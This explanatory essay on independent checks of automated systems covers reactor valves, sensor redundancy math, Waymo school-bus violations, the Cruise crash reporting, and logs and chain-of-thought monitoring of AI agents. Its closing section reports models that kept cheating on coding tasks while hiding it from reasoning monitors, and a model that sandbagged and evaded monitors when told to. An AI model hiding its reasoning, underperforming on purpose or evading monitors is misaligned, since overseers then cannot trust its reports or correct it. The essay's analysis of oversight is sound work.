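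The President's Commission on the accident found that the light showed only that the control system had sent the valve a signal to close. The operators also worried that the reactor's cooling system was filling with water, so they cut the flow of emergency cooling water from 1,000 gallons a minute to less than 100. The commission concluded that without that cut, the core would have escaped damage even with the valve open.

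People at the plant had added the light after an incident a year earlier in which the valve had also stuck open, according to the President's Commission. But the light could not detect a stuck-open valve.

### Measuring the result of an instruction

The light would usually have been right, because a valve normally closes when it receives the signal. It could mislead the operators only when the valve failed, which was when they needed it most. There were other signs of the leak, but the operators trusted the light instead.

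An indicator connected to the valve itself would have shown that it was still open. After the accident, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) called for every plant to display the position of these valves in its control room, according to the NRC's *Task II.D Reactor Coolant System Relief and Safety Valves Testing Requirements*. EPRI, the US power industry's research institute, evaluated a method that instead measures the flow of steam, using microphone-like sensors attached to the outside of the valve or a nearby pipe. Escaping steam makes far more noise than a tightly shut valve, so the sensors can also detect a valve that is in its closed position but still leaks.

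The shuttle could have the same weakness as the plant. A "brakes on" reading on its monitor might mean that the software has sent a braking command, that the pads are pressing on the discs, or that the shuttle is slowing down. Even a wheel-speed sensor can mislead, because it reads zero when the wheels lock on ice, even if the shuttle is still sliding. A radar unit beside the road would measure the shuttle's actual speed, and no fault in the shuttle could change the reading.

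### How much a second sensor helps

Suppose the shuttle has a camera and a radar, and each misses one obstacle in 1,000. If the misses are independent, the chance that both miss a given obstacle is 1/1,000 × 1/1,000, or one in a million.

Suppose that 5% of each sensor's misses come from a cause that affects both, such as a power fault. That produces 50 joint misses per million obstacles. The other 95% still coincide by chance about 0.9 times per million, so the total is about 51 per million, compared with 1 per million if all the misses were independent.

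Reliability engineers call this calculation the *beta-factor model*. If each channel misses a fraction q of events, and a fraction β of those misses has a common cause, the chance that both channels miss an event is

βq + ((1 − β)q)².

| Share of misses with a common cause (β) | Obstacles that both sensors miss, per million |
|---|---|
| 0% | 1 |
| 1% | 11 |
| 5% | 51 |
| 10% | 101 |
| 50% | 500 |
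| 100% | 1,000 |

Adding a third sensor lowers the figure only from 51 to 50 if the shared cause would also disable that sensor. Reducing the shared causes from 5% to 1% lowers the figure to 11, so engineers usually gain more by making two sensors less alike than by adding another of the same kind.

The model simplifies by using a single β for all conditions. The same pair of sensors might have a β close to zero on a clear day and close to 100% in dense fog. A yearly average would hide the fact that the shuttle effectively has only one sensor in fog.

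It is also hard to show that β is small. By the rule of three, engineers need about 3,000 obstacles without a miss to show that one sensor misses fewer than one in 1,000. Engineers need about 270,000 obstacles without a joint miss to show directly that two sensors jointly miss fewer than 11 in a million. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) describes how testing each channel separately could reduce this effort, if engineers verify that the channels are independent or account for the dependence statistically.

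*On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017), from the driving-technology company Mobileye, aims for no more than one accident per billion hours from sensing mistakes and other faults in the car. Since nobody can realistically test-drive for a billion hours, it proposes combining several separately developed subsystems that use different technologies. Two independent subsystems could meet the target if each failed in one hour out of about 31,600. But if 5% of their failures had a common cause, they would fail together about once in 630,000 hours, which is about 1,600 times the target rate.

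The saving in test miles therefore depends on independence, which testing cannot confirm at such low failure rates, as the earlier example of two program versions showed. In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, Butler and Finelli also consider the other arguments for independence too weak to justify assuming it.

### Twenty-seven versions of one program

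Duplicate parts protect well against wear because two pumps rarely wear out at the same moment, but every copy of a program has the same bugs. Engineers therefore proposed *N-version programming*, a majority vote among separately written programs.

In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), which Butler and Finelli cited, John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested whether such programs fail independently. Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides whether to launch a missile. The researchers screened each version with 200 inputs, then ran it on a million more, chosen to resemble real use.

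Six of the programs never failed, and the worst failed on fewer than 1% of inputs. But the failures coincided too often for chance to explain, and Knight and Leveson rejected the assumption of independence at the 99% confidence level.

The table compares their results with those of a later NASA-led experiment, described in *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*. The last column gives the predicted failure rate for a vote among three versions if their failures were independent. The vote fails when at least two versions fail, so the predicted rate is about 3q², where q is the average failure rate of one version.

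| Experiment | Versions | Inputs | Failures of one version, per million | Failures of three versions voting, per million | Prediction if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knight and Leveson | 27 | 1,000,000 | 700 | 40 | 1.5 |
| NASA | 20 | 921,000 | 6,000 | 200 | 108 |

Voting reduced failures in both experiments. In Knight and Leveson's, it made them about 17 times rarer, but it would have made them nearly 500 times rarer if the program versions had failed independently. In NASA's, the reduction was much closer to the one expected from independent failures, but the researchers still rejected the hypothesis that the versions failed independently.

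Many of the faults that caused joint failures looked unrelated, and some were in different parts of the programs. Programs with different faults can still fail together if some inputs are harder than others. Suppose 1% of inputs are difficult, and each program has a 7% chance of mishandling each of these but handles all other inputs correctly. Each program then fails on 700 inputs per million. Even if two programs' mistakes on the difficult inputs are unrelated, both fail on 49 inputs per million, which is 100 times as many as if their failures were independent across all inputs. Two sensors can also fail together more often than independent sensors would when fog or a low sun makes some obstacles harder for both to detect.

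Algirdas Avizienis, a proponent of N-version programming at UCLA, and three of his former students strongly criticized the experiment. They argued that Knight and Leveson had measured a casual classroom exercise, and that a disciplined process would have removed most of the faults. In their own six-version experiment, the programmers removed 82 faults before acceptance, and only one pair of these was identical.

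Knight and Leveson answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that this was the wrong measure, since different faults can make two programs fail on the same input. The UCLA study had not published failure rates, so nobody could tell whether its programs failed independently. Its 64-page specification also prescribed algorithms, which made the designs very similar. Knight and Leveson responded to the charge of poor workmanship by noting that their programs failed less often than those in the critics' earlier experiments. Experience did not guarantee different mistakes either, as one participant with more than ten years of professional programming had faults that coincided with those of a student with none.

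The reply is convincing on the narrow point, especially because one of the critics, John Kelly, belonged to the NASA team that confirmed the result. All of the experiments used small programs and student programmers, so they don't show how large the effect is elsewhere. Knight and Leveson objected to reliability calculations that assume independence, not to N-version programming as a whole.

The question has become practical again because language models have made extra versions easy to produce. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) reports that people have started experimenting with generating many versions from one specification. If one model writes them all, they may share more mistakes than the students' programs did.

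### The identical backup on Ariane 5

The European rocket Ariane 5 had two inertial reference systems, which measure a rocket's orientation and movement. They had identical hardware and software, and one ran as a backup while the other was active. On the rocket's first flight, on 4 June 1996, both shut down about 37 seconds after the start of the flight sequence, the backup one 72-millisecond data cycle before the active unit.

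The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traced the fault to software from Ariane 4. One routine, useful only before lift-off, kept running for about 40 seconds of flight. It converted a value related to horizontal speed into a 16-bit integer, which can hold numbers up to 32,767. Ariane 5 gained horizontal speed faster than Ariane 4, so the value was too large and the conversion failed.

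The software shut down the unit in response, as its specification required. The main computer could not switch to the backup, which had already stopped for the same reason. The computer then treated a diagnostic message from the active unit as flight data and swung the nozzles to their extreme position. The rocket veered, began to break up and destroyed itself.

Shutting down a faulty unit makes sense after a random hardware failure, because the backup is probably healthy. The board found that Ariane's engineers had planned only for failures of that kind. Both units were physically sound when their software switched them off. β was 100% for this fault, so any number of identical backups would have failed too.

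Testing could have exposed the problem. The board noted that the supplier could have rotated the unit on a test table while feeding it simulated readings for Ariane 5's planned trajectory. Engineers had replaced both units with software models in the full-flight simulations.

### Do cameras, radar and lidar miss the same objects?

Cameras record light, radar uses radio waves, and lidar measures distances with laser pulses, so they should share fewer failures than two copies of one sensor. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) gives the example of direct sunlight, which can blind a camera while radar still measures distances correctly.

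The same paper describes cases in which this advantage disappears. A software fault can freeze or delay sensor data before the vehicle combines it. Bad weather can also coincide with a worn or slightly displaced sensor, and the resulting errors may look like ordinary clutter in the scene. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) similarly concludes that using different sensing principles can often reduce the influence of common factors but not eliminate it.

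*On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* acknowledges that fog, heavy rain and snow affect both cameras and lidar, but these conditions don't necessarily cause both sensors to make the same mistake. Fog might hide a child from the camera but make the lidar report an object that isn't there, in which case the shuttle would brake by luck.

Even an independent sensor adds little if it misses many objects itself. *TransCAR* (2023) counted the objects each sensor missed in nuScenes, a public collection of recorded drives. Radar missed 36% of cars and 78% of pedestrians, far more than lidar did, partly because it had a narrow vertical field of view and its beams were too wide to pick out small objects. If a camera misses one pedestrian in 1,000, adding a radar that misses 78% would lower the figure only to 0.78 in 1,000, even if the two sensors' misses were completely independent.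 The paper suggests that mounting the radar higher, for instance on the roof, might help.

Sensors that rely on different physics can still make some of the same errors because of their software. Most perception systems use neural networks to turn sensor data into a list of objects, and *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help* (2021) measured whether separate networks make the same errors on data from one sensor. The correlation was rarely below 0.5, even when the networks had different designs and training data. If two networks each have a miss rate of one in 1,000, a correlation of 0.5 means about 500 joint misses per million, so the second network only halves the number of misses. According to the paper, this finding does not directly apply to cameras, radar and lidar, but nobody should assume they are independent.

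Overall accuracy scores do not show how much an independent sensor adds, because two sensors that each miss 10% of objects might miss the same ones or entirely different ones. *Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving* (2026) therefore compares a camera-based detector with a lidar-based one object by object and looks for object attributes that explain the disagreements.

A simple count of disagreements can mislead, because sensors that miss the same obstacles more often disagree less. For example, the shuttle's camera and radar each miss 1,000 obstacles in a million. If their misses are independent, they disagree about 1,998 times. If 5% of the misses have a common cause, they disagree only about 1,898 times, even though this is more dangerous. To find the joint misses, engineers need another source, such as people who examine the recordings and mark every obstacle.

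### Degrees of independence

Two sensors can be independent in one respect but not in another. The table lists some things they can share, using the shuttle as an example.

| What the sensors share | How both can fail | A more independent arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| Physical principle | A low sun blinds two cameras | A camera and a radar |
| Power and data path | A blown fuse cuts off both, or one faulty computer corrupts both sets of data | Separate batteries and radio links |
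| Software | Both use a program that discards slow-moving objects as noise | Separately written programs |
| Builder | Engineers at one company assume that cyclists never ride towards the shuttle | Different suppliers |
| Owner | The shuttle's operator postpones cleaning both, or withholds their records | A roadside sensor that the city owns |
| Source of payment | Everyone who checks the data loses money if the shuttle stops running | A checker who earns the same whatever the data show |

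The rows can't be ranked on a single scale. A city's roadside camera is independent of the shuttle's operator, but it uses the same physical principle as the shuttle's own camera, so fog can obscure the view of both. A radar unit that the operator buys from another supplier copes better with fog, but the operator can still withhold its records. The kind of independence that matters depends on whether people are worried about problems like glare, which call for a sensor that uses different physics, or about concealment, which calls for a sensor with a different owner.

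If the radar sends its readings through the shuttle's main computer, a fault there can change them, and a program running there could alter them to hide what it did. A sensor is fully independent only if its readings reach the people or machines that use them without passing through the main computer.

Koopman's *Independence and Safety* concentrates on pay and other incentives. It is about the people who review the safety of driverless cars, but the argument extends to sensors, because people decide where to put a sensor, what should trigger an alarm and who should hear about it. ISO 26262, the car industry's standard for system failures, grades reviewers by how independent they are of the work. The lowest grade requires only that the reviewer didn't do the work, and the highest requires someone from another department.

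Koopman points out that working in another department does not free a reviewer from pressure, since the reviewer may still hold stock options worth millions of dollars that become worthless if the company misses its launch date. An outside consultant who helps a company prepare for an assessment can't then assess that company independently. He defines a review as independent if the reviewers are competent and have no substantial incentive to reach a particular conclusion, beyond their duty to use sound professional judgment. UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous products, requires reviewers to disclose conflicts of interest and, for life-critical systems, requires an outside body to accredit their independence.

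A company that earned a fee for every violation its roadside sensors recorded would have the opposite incentive, to make them too sensitive. Koopman's definition also rules out this arrangement, because the company would profit from a particular answer.

He adds that an independent assessment has limited value if managers can ignore it. If a company cannot release a vehicle without a favourable assessment, people under pressure to meet the deadline are also under pressure to pass the assessment. The equivalent for a sensor is a rule that fixes in advance what happens after an alarm, such as taking the shuttle out of service until someone has inspected its brakes.

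### When two sensors disagree

If the camera reports a clear road and the radar reports an obstacle, at least one of them is wrong, but the two readings alone do not reveal which. The shuttle must still either brake or keep going. Engineers can make it brake when either sensor reports an obstacle or only when both do. They can also add a third sensor and make it brake when at least two of the three report an obstacle.

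The table compares these rules, assuming that each sensor misses one obstacle in 1,000, raises a false alarm on one clear trip in 1,000, and errs independently of the others.

| Rule | Missed, per million obstacles | False alarms, per million clear trips |
|---|---|---|
| Rely on one sensor | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Brake if either of two reports an obstacle | 1 | 1,999 |
| Brake only if both report one | 1,999 | 1 |
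| Brake if at least two of three report one | 3 | 3 |

With two sensors, engineers have to choose between missing more obstacles and braking more often when nothing is there. If both sensors must detect an obstacle before the shuttle brakes, it misses nearly twice as many as it would with one sensor. A vote among three sensors reduces both errors, but how much again depends on whether the sensors fail independently. If 5% of misses have a cause that affects all three, the shuttle misses about 53 obstacles per million instead of three.

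A vote can also overrule the only sensor that is right. Suppose the shuttle has two cameras and a radar, and a low sun hides a child from both cameras. The radar detects her, but the cameras outvote it and the shuttle drives on. Three sensors that use different physical principles would be safer, though one may be much less accurate than the others, as radar is at detecting pedestrians.

The shuttle can slow down as soon as two sensors disagree, before determining which one is right. This gives it time to collect more readings, and it can also save the data for engineers to examine. A rocket has no such cautious option, so its designers have to decide in advance which readings the computer will use.

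### Sorting real alarms from false ones

Suppose an independent roadside sensor checks whether the shuttle stops for obstacles. The shuttle fails on one trip in 100,000. The sensor detects 99% of these failures and raises a false alarm on 0.1% of normal trips. Because failures are so rare, almost all of the sensor's alarms will be false, as with the shuttle's own monitor.

Ten million trips would include 100 failures, of which the sensor would detect 99. It would also raise about 10,000 false alarms, so only about 1% of its alarms would be real. For half the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall a hundredfold, to about one trip in 100,000.

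A shuttle service that made 10,000 trips a day would have about ten alarms a day and one real failure every ten days. A reviewer who spent five minutes on each recording could review a day's alarms in less than an hour. If the shuttle is meant to make an emergency stop in response to an alarm, a person or an automated system has to sort the alarms first.

A second check could help separate real alarms from false ones. If it is as accurate as the first and independent of it, it would confirm 98 of the 99 real alarms and only ten of the 10,000 false ones, so 91% of the confirmed alarms would be real. But suppose 5% of the false alarms have a cause that also triggers the second check, such as a plastic bag that both checks classify as a child. About 510 false alarms would then be confirmed, and only 16% of the confirmed alarms would be real.

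According to the President's Commission, more than 100 alarms went off early in the Three Mile Island accident, and the operators had no way to suppress the unimportant ones. The printer that recorded the alarms ran more than an hour behind and at one point jammed. The firm that designed the plant had recognized the danger of too many alarms but never resolved it. Investigators later got much of their data from a separate recorder that the reactor's manufacturer had installed temporarily for the plant's start-up and never removed.

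## Driverless cars observed by outsiders

School buses in Austin, Texas, carry cameras that record vehicles passing a stopped bus. The school district installed them to catch human drivers, but from August 2025 they also recorded Waymo's driverless cars. Waymo had no control over the recordings, so the cameras were independent sensors of its cars' behavior.

### Cameras on 519 buses

Every US state requires drivers to stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out, because children may be crossing. According to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*, Austin's school district fitted all 519 of its buses in 2024 with cameras from BusPatrol, a company that catches drivers who break this rule. That was about a year before the start of the 2025–26 school year, from which the district counts the Waymo cases. Kris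 Hafezizadeh, who runs the district's transport, said the cars treated a school bus like a stop sign, and that some did not stop at all. One car stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was crossing, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026).

In Atlanta, evidence that a Waymo car had driven around a stopped school bus depended on someone happening to be there. A local television station showed the September 2025 incident (Michigan Public, 2025), and NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October. According to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), the car stopped at a side street on 22 September, then steered around the front of the bus, near students who were getting off, and drove past the bus's entire left side. NHTSA counted one incident reported by the media and none by the manufacturer.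 Because Waymo's cars were covering about two million miles a week, the agency thought it very likely that similar incidents had already happened.

Waymo told the Austin district on 5 November that software updates had resolved the problem. On 20 November the district's lawyer replied that Waymo's cars had committed five more violations since then, and demanded that the company keep them off the road from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. Waymo refused, according to CBS News' *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses* (2025). On 24 November NHTSA's head of defect investigations took up the district's letter. Topka (2025), in *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, asked Waymo whether it would suspend driving during those hours, had a fix, or planned a recall.

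In early December Hafezizadeh lent Waymo a parking lot and seven buses of different makes, and the company tested two cars there for four hours. He said two or three more violations followed the test. A test that short could expose a car that never stops for buses, but not a fault that appears once in several hundred encounters.

Waymo filed a recall on 10 December, covering 3,067 vehicles.

### Why the cars drove on

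The cars had recognized the buses. Waymo explained the fault in its recall filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Waymo designs its cars to avoid holding up certain priority vehicles, including school buses. A software release dated 20 August, which reached most of the fleet in mid-September, changed how the cars predicted other road users' behavior. After that, a car waiting beside a stopped bus could determine that it was blocking the bus and drive on to get out of the way.

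A second sensor on the car would not have helped, because the error was in the car's decision. A runtime monitor might have helped, because the rule "do not pass a bus while its stop arm is out" is easy to state. An outside camera can catch this kind of fault even if no one knows its cause, because it records only whether the car passed the bus.

Waymo also detected the problem itself. According to the filing, its field monitoring found the first known case, on 22 September, when a car slowed to 5 mph for a bus and then continued. The Atlanta incident happened on the same day, but that car stopped first, so these may be two separate events. In October, Waymo's engineers traced a rise in such events to the new software. The company decided on 30 October to release a fix outside its normal schedule, and installed it on all affected cars between 5 and 17 November.

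This account is plausible, but Waymo wrote it after the district and NHTSA had confronted the company. It does not give the number of events that internal monitoring found, so outsiders cannot tell how many the bus cameras missed.

Koopman, in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, asked whether the behaviour was old or new. If it was old, Waymo had either missed it or left it alone. If it was new, the fleet's earlier miles had not predicted how the latest software would behave around school buses. The filing dates the behaviour to the August release, which supports the view that it was new. However, Blad (2026), in *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities*, reported that Atlanta's schools had recorded nine Waymo violations since May 2025, and any before 20 August must have had another cause.

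### A wrong answer from remote assistance

On 12 January 2026, at about 7:55 a.m., a school bus stopped on a five-lane street in Austin to pick up students. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but cannot impose penalties, reconstructed the events in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop. Three other cars then passed the bus in the lane beside it.

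Three cars had already passed the school bus when the Waymo car sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" A fourth passed before an assistant in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The Waymo car then drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out, and so did the car behind it. Six vehicles passed the bus in total, and nobody was hurt.

The car was safely stopped when it requested help, and it moved after a person mistakenly told it that the bus's signals were not active. The November fix did not address this kind of error, because it only prevented cars from deciding on their own to get out of a bus's way.

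The bus's cameras could show the car stopping and then driving on, but the recalled fault looked the same from outside. The cameras could not record the exchange with the assistant in Michigan. Investigators needed information from inside the company to tell the two causes apart. Waymo and the school district are parties to the NTSB investigation. The preliminary report, released in March, does not explain why the assistant answered wrongly.

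### How many violations there were

Published counts differ, mostly because they cover different dates or different kinds of event.

| Count | What it covers | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | Citations between 25 September and 14 November 2025 that Waymo linked to the recalled fault | Waymo's filing with NHTSA |
| 19 | Incidents in Austin that the district cited in its letter of 20 November | Topka |
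| 20 | Citations in Austin by 1 December | CBS News |
| 24 | Violations in Austin by mid-January 2026 | School Transportation News |
| 23 | Incidents in Austin, in a report of 29 January | Blad |
| 6, later 9 | Violations in Atlanta, reported in December and January | CBS News; Blad |

The two January figures for Austin differ by one, and neither source explains why. The gap between 12 and 19 matters more. If each of the 19 incidents led to a citation, Waymo linked at most 12 of them to the fault it recalled, and at least seven had another cause or one that Waymo had not established.

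On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, an investigation into whether a recall worked. It noted that most of the incidents it had identified happened after 17 November 2025, when Waymo finished installing the fix. The agency announced the query on 9 November and said it covered 2,895 vehicles, 172 fewer than the recall, possibly because Waymo has retired some cars.

NHTSA did not publish a total, but the Austin figures give a minimum. The district had 19 incidents by 20 November, five of them after Waymo's letter of 5 November, so 14 came before the fix. If NHTSA counted those 14, at least 15 incidents must have come after the fix to make up a majority. At most ten of these can be in Austin's count to mid-January, so NHTSA must know of at least five others, from later in 2026 or from other cities.

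### Comparing the cars with human drivers

Waymo has a commercial interest in keeping its cars on the road at school hours. Its chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, points out in CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses* that none of these events involved a collision. He says Waymo's cars safely handle thousands of school-bus encounters every week, and that the company is confident their performance is "superior to human drivers".

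The bus cameras record only vehicles that fail to stop or fail to stay stopped. Nobody has published a count of the Waymo cars that waited correctly, so the 24 violations could represent a very low rate or a very high one.

The district's figures give a rough idea of how common Waymo's cars would have to be for its claim to hold. Austin's cameras record a little over 7,000 violations a year by all drivers, down from between 10,000 and 12,000 before the cameras. About half the school year had passed by mid-January, so all drivers would have committed about 3,500 violations by then, and Waymo's 24 were about one in 150 of those. Its cars did better than average only if they made up more than one in 150 of the vehicles that met a stopped bus. Koopman, who has worked on self-driving safety for about 30 years, roughly calculates that Waymo is perhaps ten times worse than human drivers. He does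 not show his working, but his estimate would be right if Waymo's cars were about one in 1,500 of the vehicles that met a stopped bus.

Waymo's national figure can't replace the missing count. If "thousands" means 3,000 encounters a week, there would be 60,000 over 20 weeks, and the 33 violations in Austin and Atlanta would be about one per 1,800 encounters. But that rate compares violations in two cities with encounters in every city where Waymo operates. According to Blad, the Los Angeles school district had no documented violations, but this means little unless someone was checking for them as carefully as Austin does with its cameras.

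Human drivers are a low standard. A national association of school transport directors estimates that they illegally pass school buses 42 million times a year, and on 12 January five other vehicles passed the bus that the Waymo car had stopped for. But according to Koopman, only 2% of Austin's human offenders are caught again, whereas Waymo's cars all run the same software, so a fault can repeat across the fleet until the company removes it. He suggests penalty points for driverless fleets, which would force a company to stop operating in some conditions after repeated violations.

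Waymo's best evidence of improvement is its statement in November 2026 that it had received no citations since March. Excluding the summer holiday, that is nearly five months of school, about as long as it took Austin to record the first 24 violations. At the old rate, Austin alone would have recorded about 20 more, so luck is unlikely to explain the change. Either the cars now stop more reliably, or they meet fewer stopped buses, or fewer violations lead to citations. The school districts could check the last possibility against their own recordings. Distinguishing between the first two would require data on how often the cars still meet a stopped bus.

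### A crash that the car misread

The Austin district could release its evidence without asking Waymo, but much of the important evidence about the Cruise crash in San Francisco on 2 October 2023 belonged to Cruise, the company under investigation.

After another driver knocked the pedestrian into its path, the Cruise car braked but ran her over. According to Cruise's recall filing that November, the software registered a collision but classified it as a side impact. Cruise had programmed its cars to pull over and clear the lane, if they could, after a side impact, which would have been sensible for a minor scrape. Because of the misclassification, the car moved off again, dragging the woman underneath.

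The car's cameras recorded the impact and the dragging. Cruise employees met regulators the next day. California's DMV said the employees showed it the video only up to the car's first stop, and that it learned of the second movement from another government agency. Cruise maintained that it had shown the full video. A law firm that Cruise hired to investigate concluded that employees had meant to play all of it, that internet trouble probably interrupted it in some meetings, and that employees had not mentioned the dragging aloud. Although Cruise had hired the firm, this finding reflected poorly on the company.

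Cruise's written report to NHTSA also left out the dragging. In November 2024, the company admitted to federal prosecutors that it had filed a false report and agreed to pay a $500,000 fine.

The car's cameras had worked, so adding more would not have solved this problem. Regulators needed their own copy of the recording, or a recording from someone else.

### Cars in construction zones

Waymo's next large recall, in June 2026, concerned freeway construction zones and covered 3,871 vehicles. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) lists one event on 11 April and five on 19 April in which cars drove past ramp-closure signs into planned construction zones in Phoenix. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had made changes. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones into lanes where construction was under way. Waymo restricted freeway driving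 again, decided on a recall on 8 June, and began resuming freeway service on 25 June.

The filing gives the dates of Waymo's safety committee meetings but not how the company learned of the events. Outsiders saw at least one such case in May. In CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*, passenger Elliot Slade recalls that his robotaxi sped up as it drove through a construction zone and that police chased it.

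Waymo gave two explanations for its cars entering freeway construction zones. In some cases the software gave too much weight to avoiding other freeway hazards, and a car that had recognized the zone could record that it had entered anyway. In other cases the software failed to recognize the zone, so an automatic search of the car's records for "entered construction zone" would find nothing. Checking the car's position against the road agency's list of planned closures would still reveal the error. The recall included operational changes to identify planned construction zones and keep cars out of them.

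The changes did not prevent two more failures. On 5 November, three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, California Highway Patrol officers were slowing traffic on Interstate 280 to clear debris when a Waymo car tried to pass them, and they blocked it with their vehicles. People in another car filmed this, and the video drew more than 3.3 million views, according to Police1's *Driverless Waymo tries to pass CHP traffic break*. The patrol said it had not been in contact with Waymo about the incident. Outsiders thus detected the second failure as it happened. Neither the DMV nor Waymo has said publicly who first reported the first.

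On 11 November California's DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. According to The Straits Times' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*, the department called them an "imminent hazard" because they kept entering zones where people were working. It also said the latest incidents came after Waymo had taken corrective action over those in May. Waymo replied that the Route 101 incidents had caused no injuries or collisions. The company also restricted freeway driving in its other markets, but said it would continue freeway tests with specialists at the wheel.

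Waymo can regain access by giving the DMV evidence that its cars detect construction zones and emergency vehicles and respond to them correctly. The DMV will review that evidence, but most of it will presumably come from Waymo. Road crews and the highway patrol could provide a separate check by reporting every car that enters a closure.

### Who may see the data

US federal reporting rules focus on crashes. When a Waymo car hit a child near a school in Santa Monica on 23 January 2026, the company told NHTSA the same day. Five days later it filed the crash report required by the agency's standing order, according to NHTSA (2026). The child had run out from behind a double-parked SUV and suffered minor injuries. Waymo said that the car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before it hit her, and that its model predicted an attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph. The crash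 report alerts the regulator to such an event, but an outsider would need the car's recordings to check the speeds, and details of the model to check the comparison.

A car that passes a school bus without touching anyone does not trigger a crash report. NHTSA learned of the Atlanta case from the media and cited the Austin school district's letter when it questioned Waymo about that city.

California's new rules require companies to give the DMV details of any incident involving their cars within 72 hours, according to KTVU's *Autonomous vehicles will start getting traffic tickets on California streets*. Police can also cite the companies for traffic violations, which creates a record the companies do not write themselves. Emergency officials can declare a temporary zone that driverless cars must leave and may not enter. A company whose cars ignore such a zone may face restrictions or lose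 its permit for a time, according to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*.

In Congress, the main dispute has been over who checks a company's argument that its vehicles are safe. Representative Bob Latta, an Ohio Republican, introduced the SELF DRIVE Act in February 2026, saying that driverless vehicles could protect millions of Americans from crashes. The bill would require companies to set out their argument in a safety case. The Owner-Operator Independent Drivers Association, which represents truckers who could lose work to driverless trucks, objected that the government would not have to verify it. *Don’t take the driverless trucking company’s word for it, OOIDA says* (2026), an article in the association's publication Land Line, adds that companies would not have to submit the safety case before deployment,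 and possibly not at all.

The truckers have an interest in the outcome, but their objection could still be valid. A safety case that nobody outside the company reads may still improve the company's engineering, but the public can't check it. Federal review could also miss later faults unless companies had to update their safety cases with each change and report what their cars did afterwards. For example, a reviewer who read Waymo's safety case in July 2025 could not have found a fault that first appeared in the August release. Representative Kevin Mullin, a Democrat from California, criticized the bill for adding no meaningful data requirements to the collision reports that NHTSA already collects. The bill had two co-sponsors in early March.

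The European Union's 2022 regulation on fully automated vehicles requires manufacturers to monitor their vehicles in use and report safety-relevant events to the authority that approved the vehicles. Regulators can then learn of some dangerous behaviour before it causes a crash. But the manufacturer collects the data, so a construction zone that its software never recognized could be missing from its reports.

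## Detecting failures of unsupervised AI software agents

A software agent, a program that uses an AI language model to carry out tasks on computers, can't be filmed the way the cameras on Austin's school buses could film Waymo's cars on the street. People find out what it did from computer records, some of which the agent itself writes.

### Records as sensors

Suppose a company's agent pays invoices overnight and one morning reports that it has paid 40. That statement is self-report, as is any log the agent writes. The finance team can check the statement against records the agent doesn't write, which serve as independent sensors.

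| Record | What it can show | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Action log, kept by the software that runs the agent | The commands the agent issued | Whether the commands worked |
| Network traffic | Which outside computers the agent contacted, and when | The content of encrypted messages |
| State of the systems the agent used | New files, changed settings, new user accounts | Changes that the agent later reversed |
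| Records of the people affected | Payments that reached the suppliers' banks | Which agent sent a payment, and why |

The company keeps the first three records on its own computers, so they are independent only if the agent cannot change them. The suppliers' banks record the money arriving and keep those records elsewhere. An action log has the same weakness as the valve light at Three Mile Island, since it may show only that the agent sent an instruction.

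### Why stated reasoning is self-report

Many agents write out their reasoning in ordinary language before they act. Developers call this text the *chain of thought*, and they often have a second AI model read it for signs of misconduct. Unlike a bank statement, the chain of thought can reveal a plan before the agent carries it out. But it is a self-report, because the model being checked writes it.

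In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025), Baker and colleagues at OpenAI tested the value of monitoring a model's reasoning. A monitor that read the reasoning caught far more cheating on programming tasks than one that saw only the model's actions. However, when they trained a model to avoid incriminating reasoning, it often kept cheating without mentioning it. Another 2025 paper, with several OpenAI co-authors, called this kind of monitoring valuable but "fragile", according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says Humans Need to Be Able to Monitor How AI Thinks*.

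OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra, released on 3 September 2026, has more control over its chain of thought than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers pushed Astra to evade the monitors, it could deliberately underperform in evaluations without being detected. It also sometimes escaped detection when they asked it to carry out certain kinds of sabotage.

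OpenAI cautions that these findings come largely from tests in which it told Astra to evade monitoring. It found no evidence that Astra hides reasoning in innocent-looking text, and its evaluations show Astra violating safety and security restrictions less often than Sol. But Astra's system card, quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*, reports a decrease in monitorability on OpenAI's standard evaluations.

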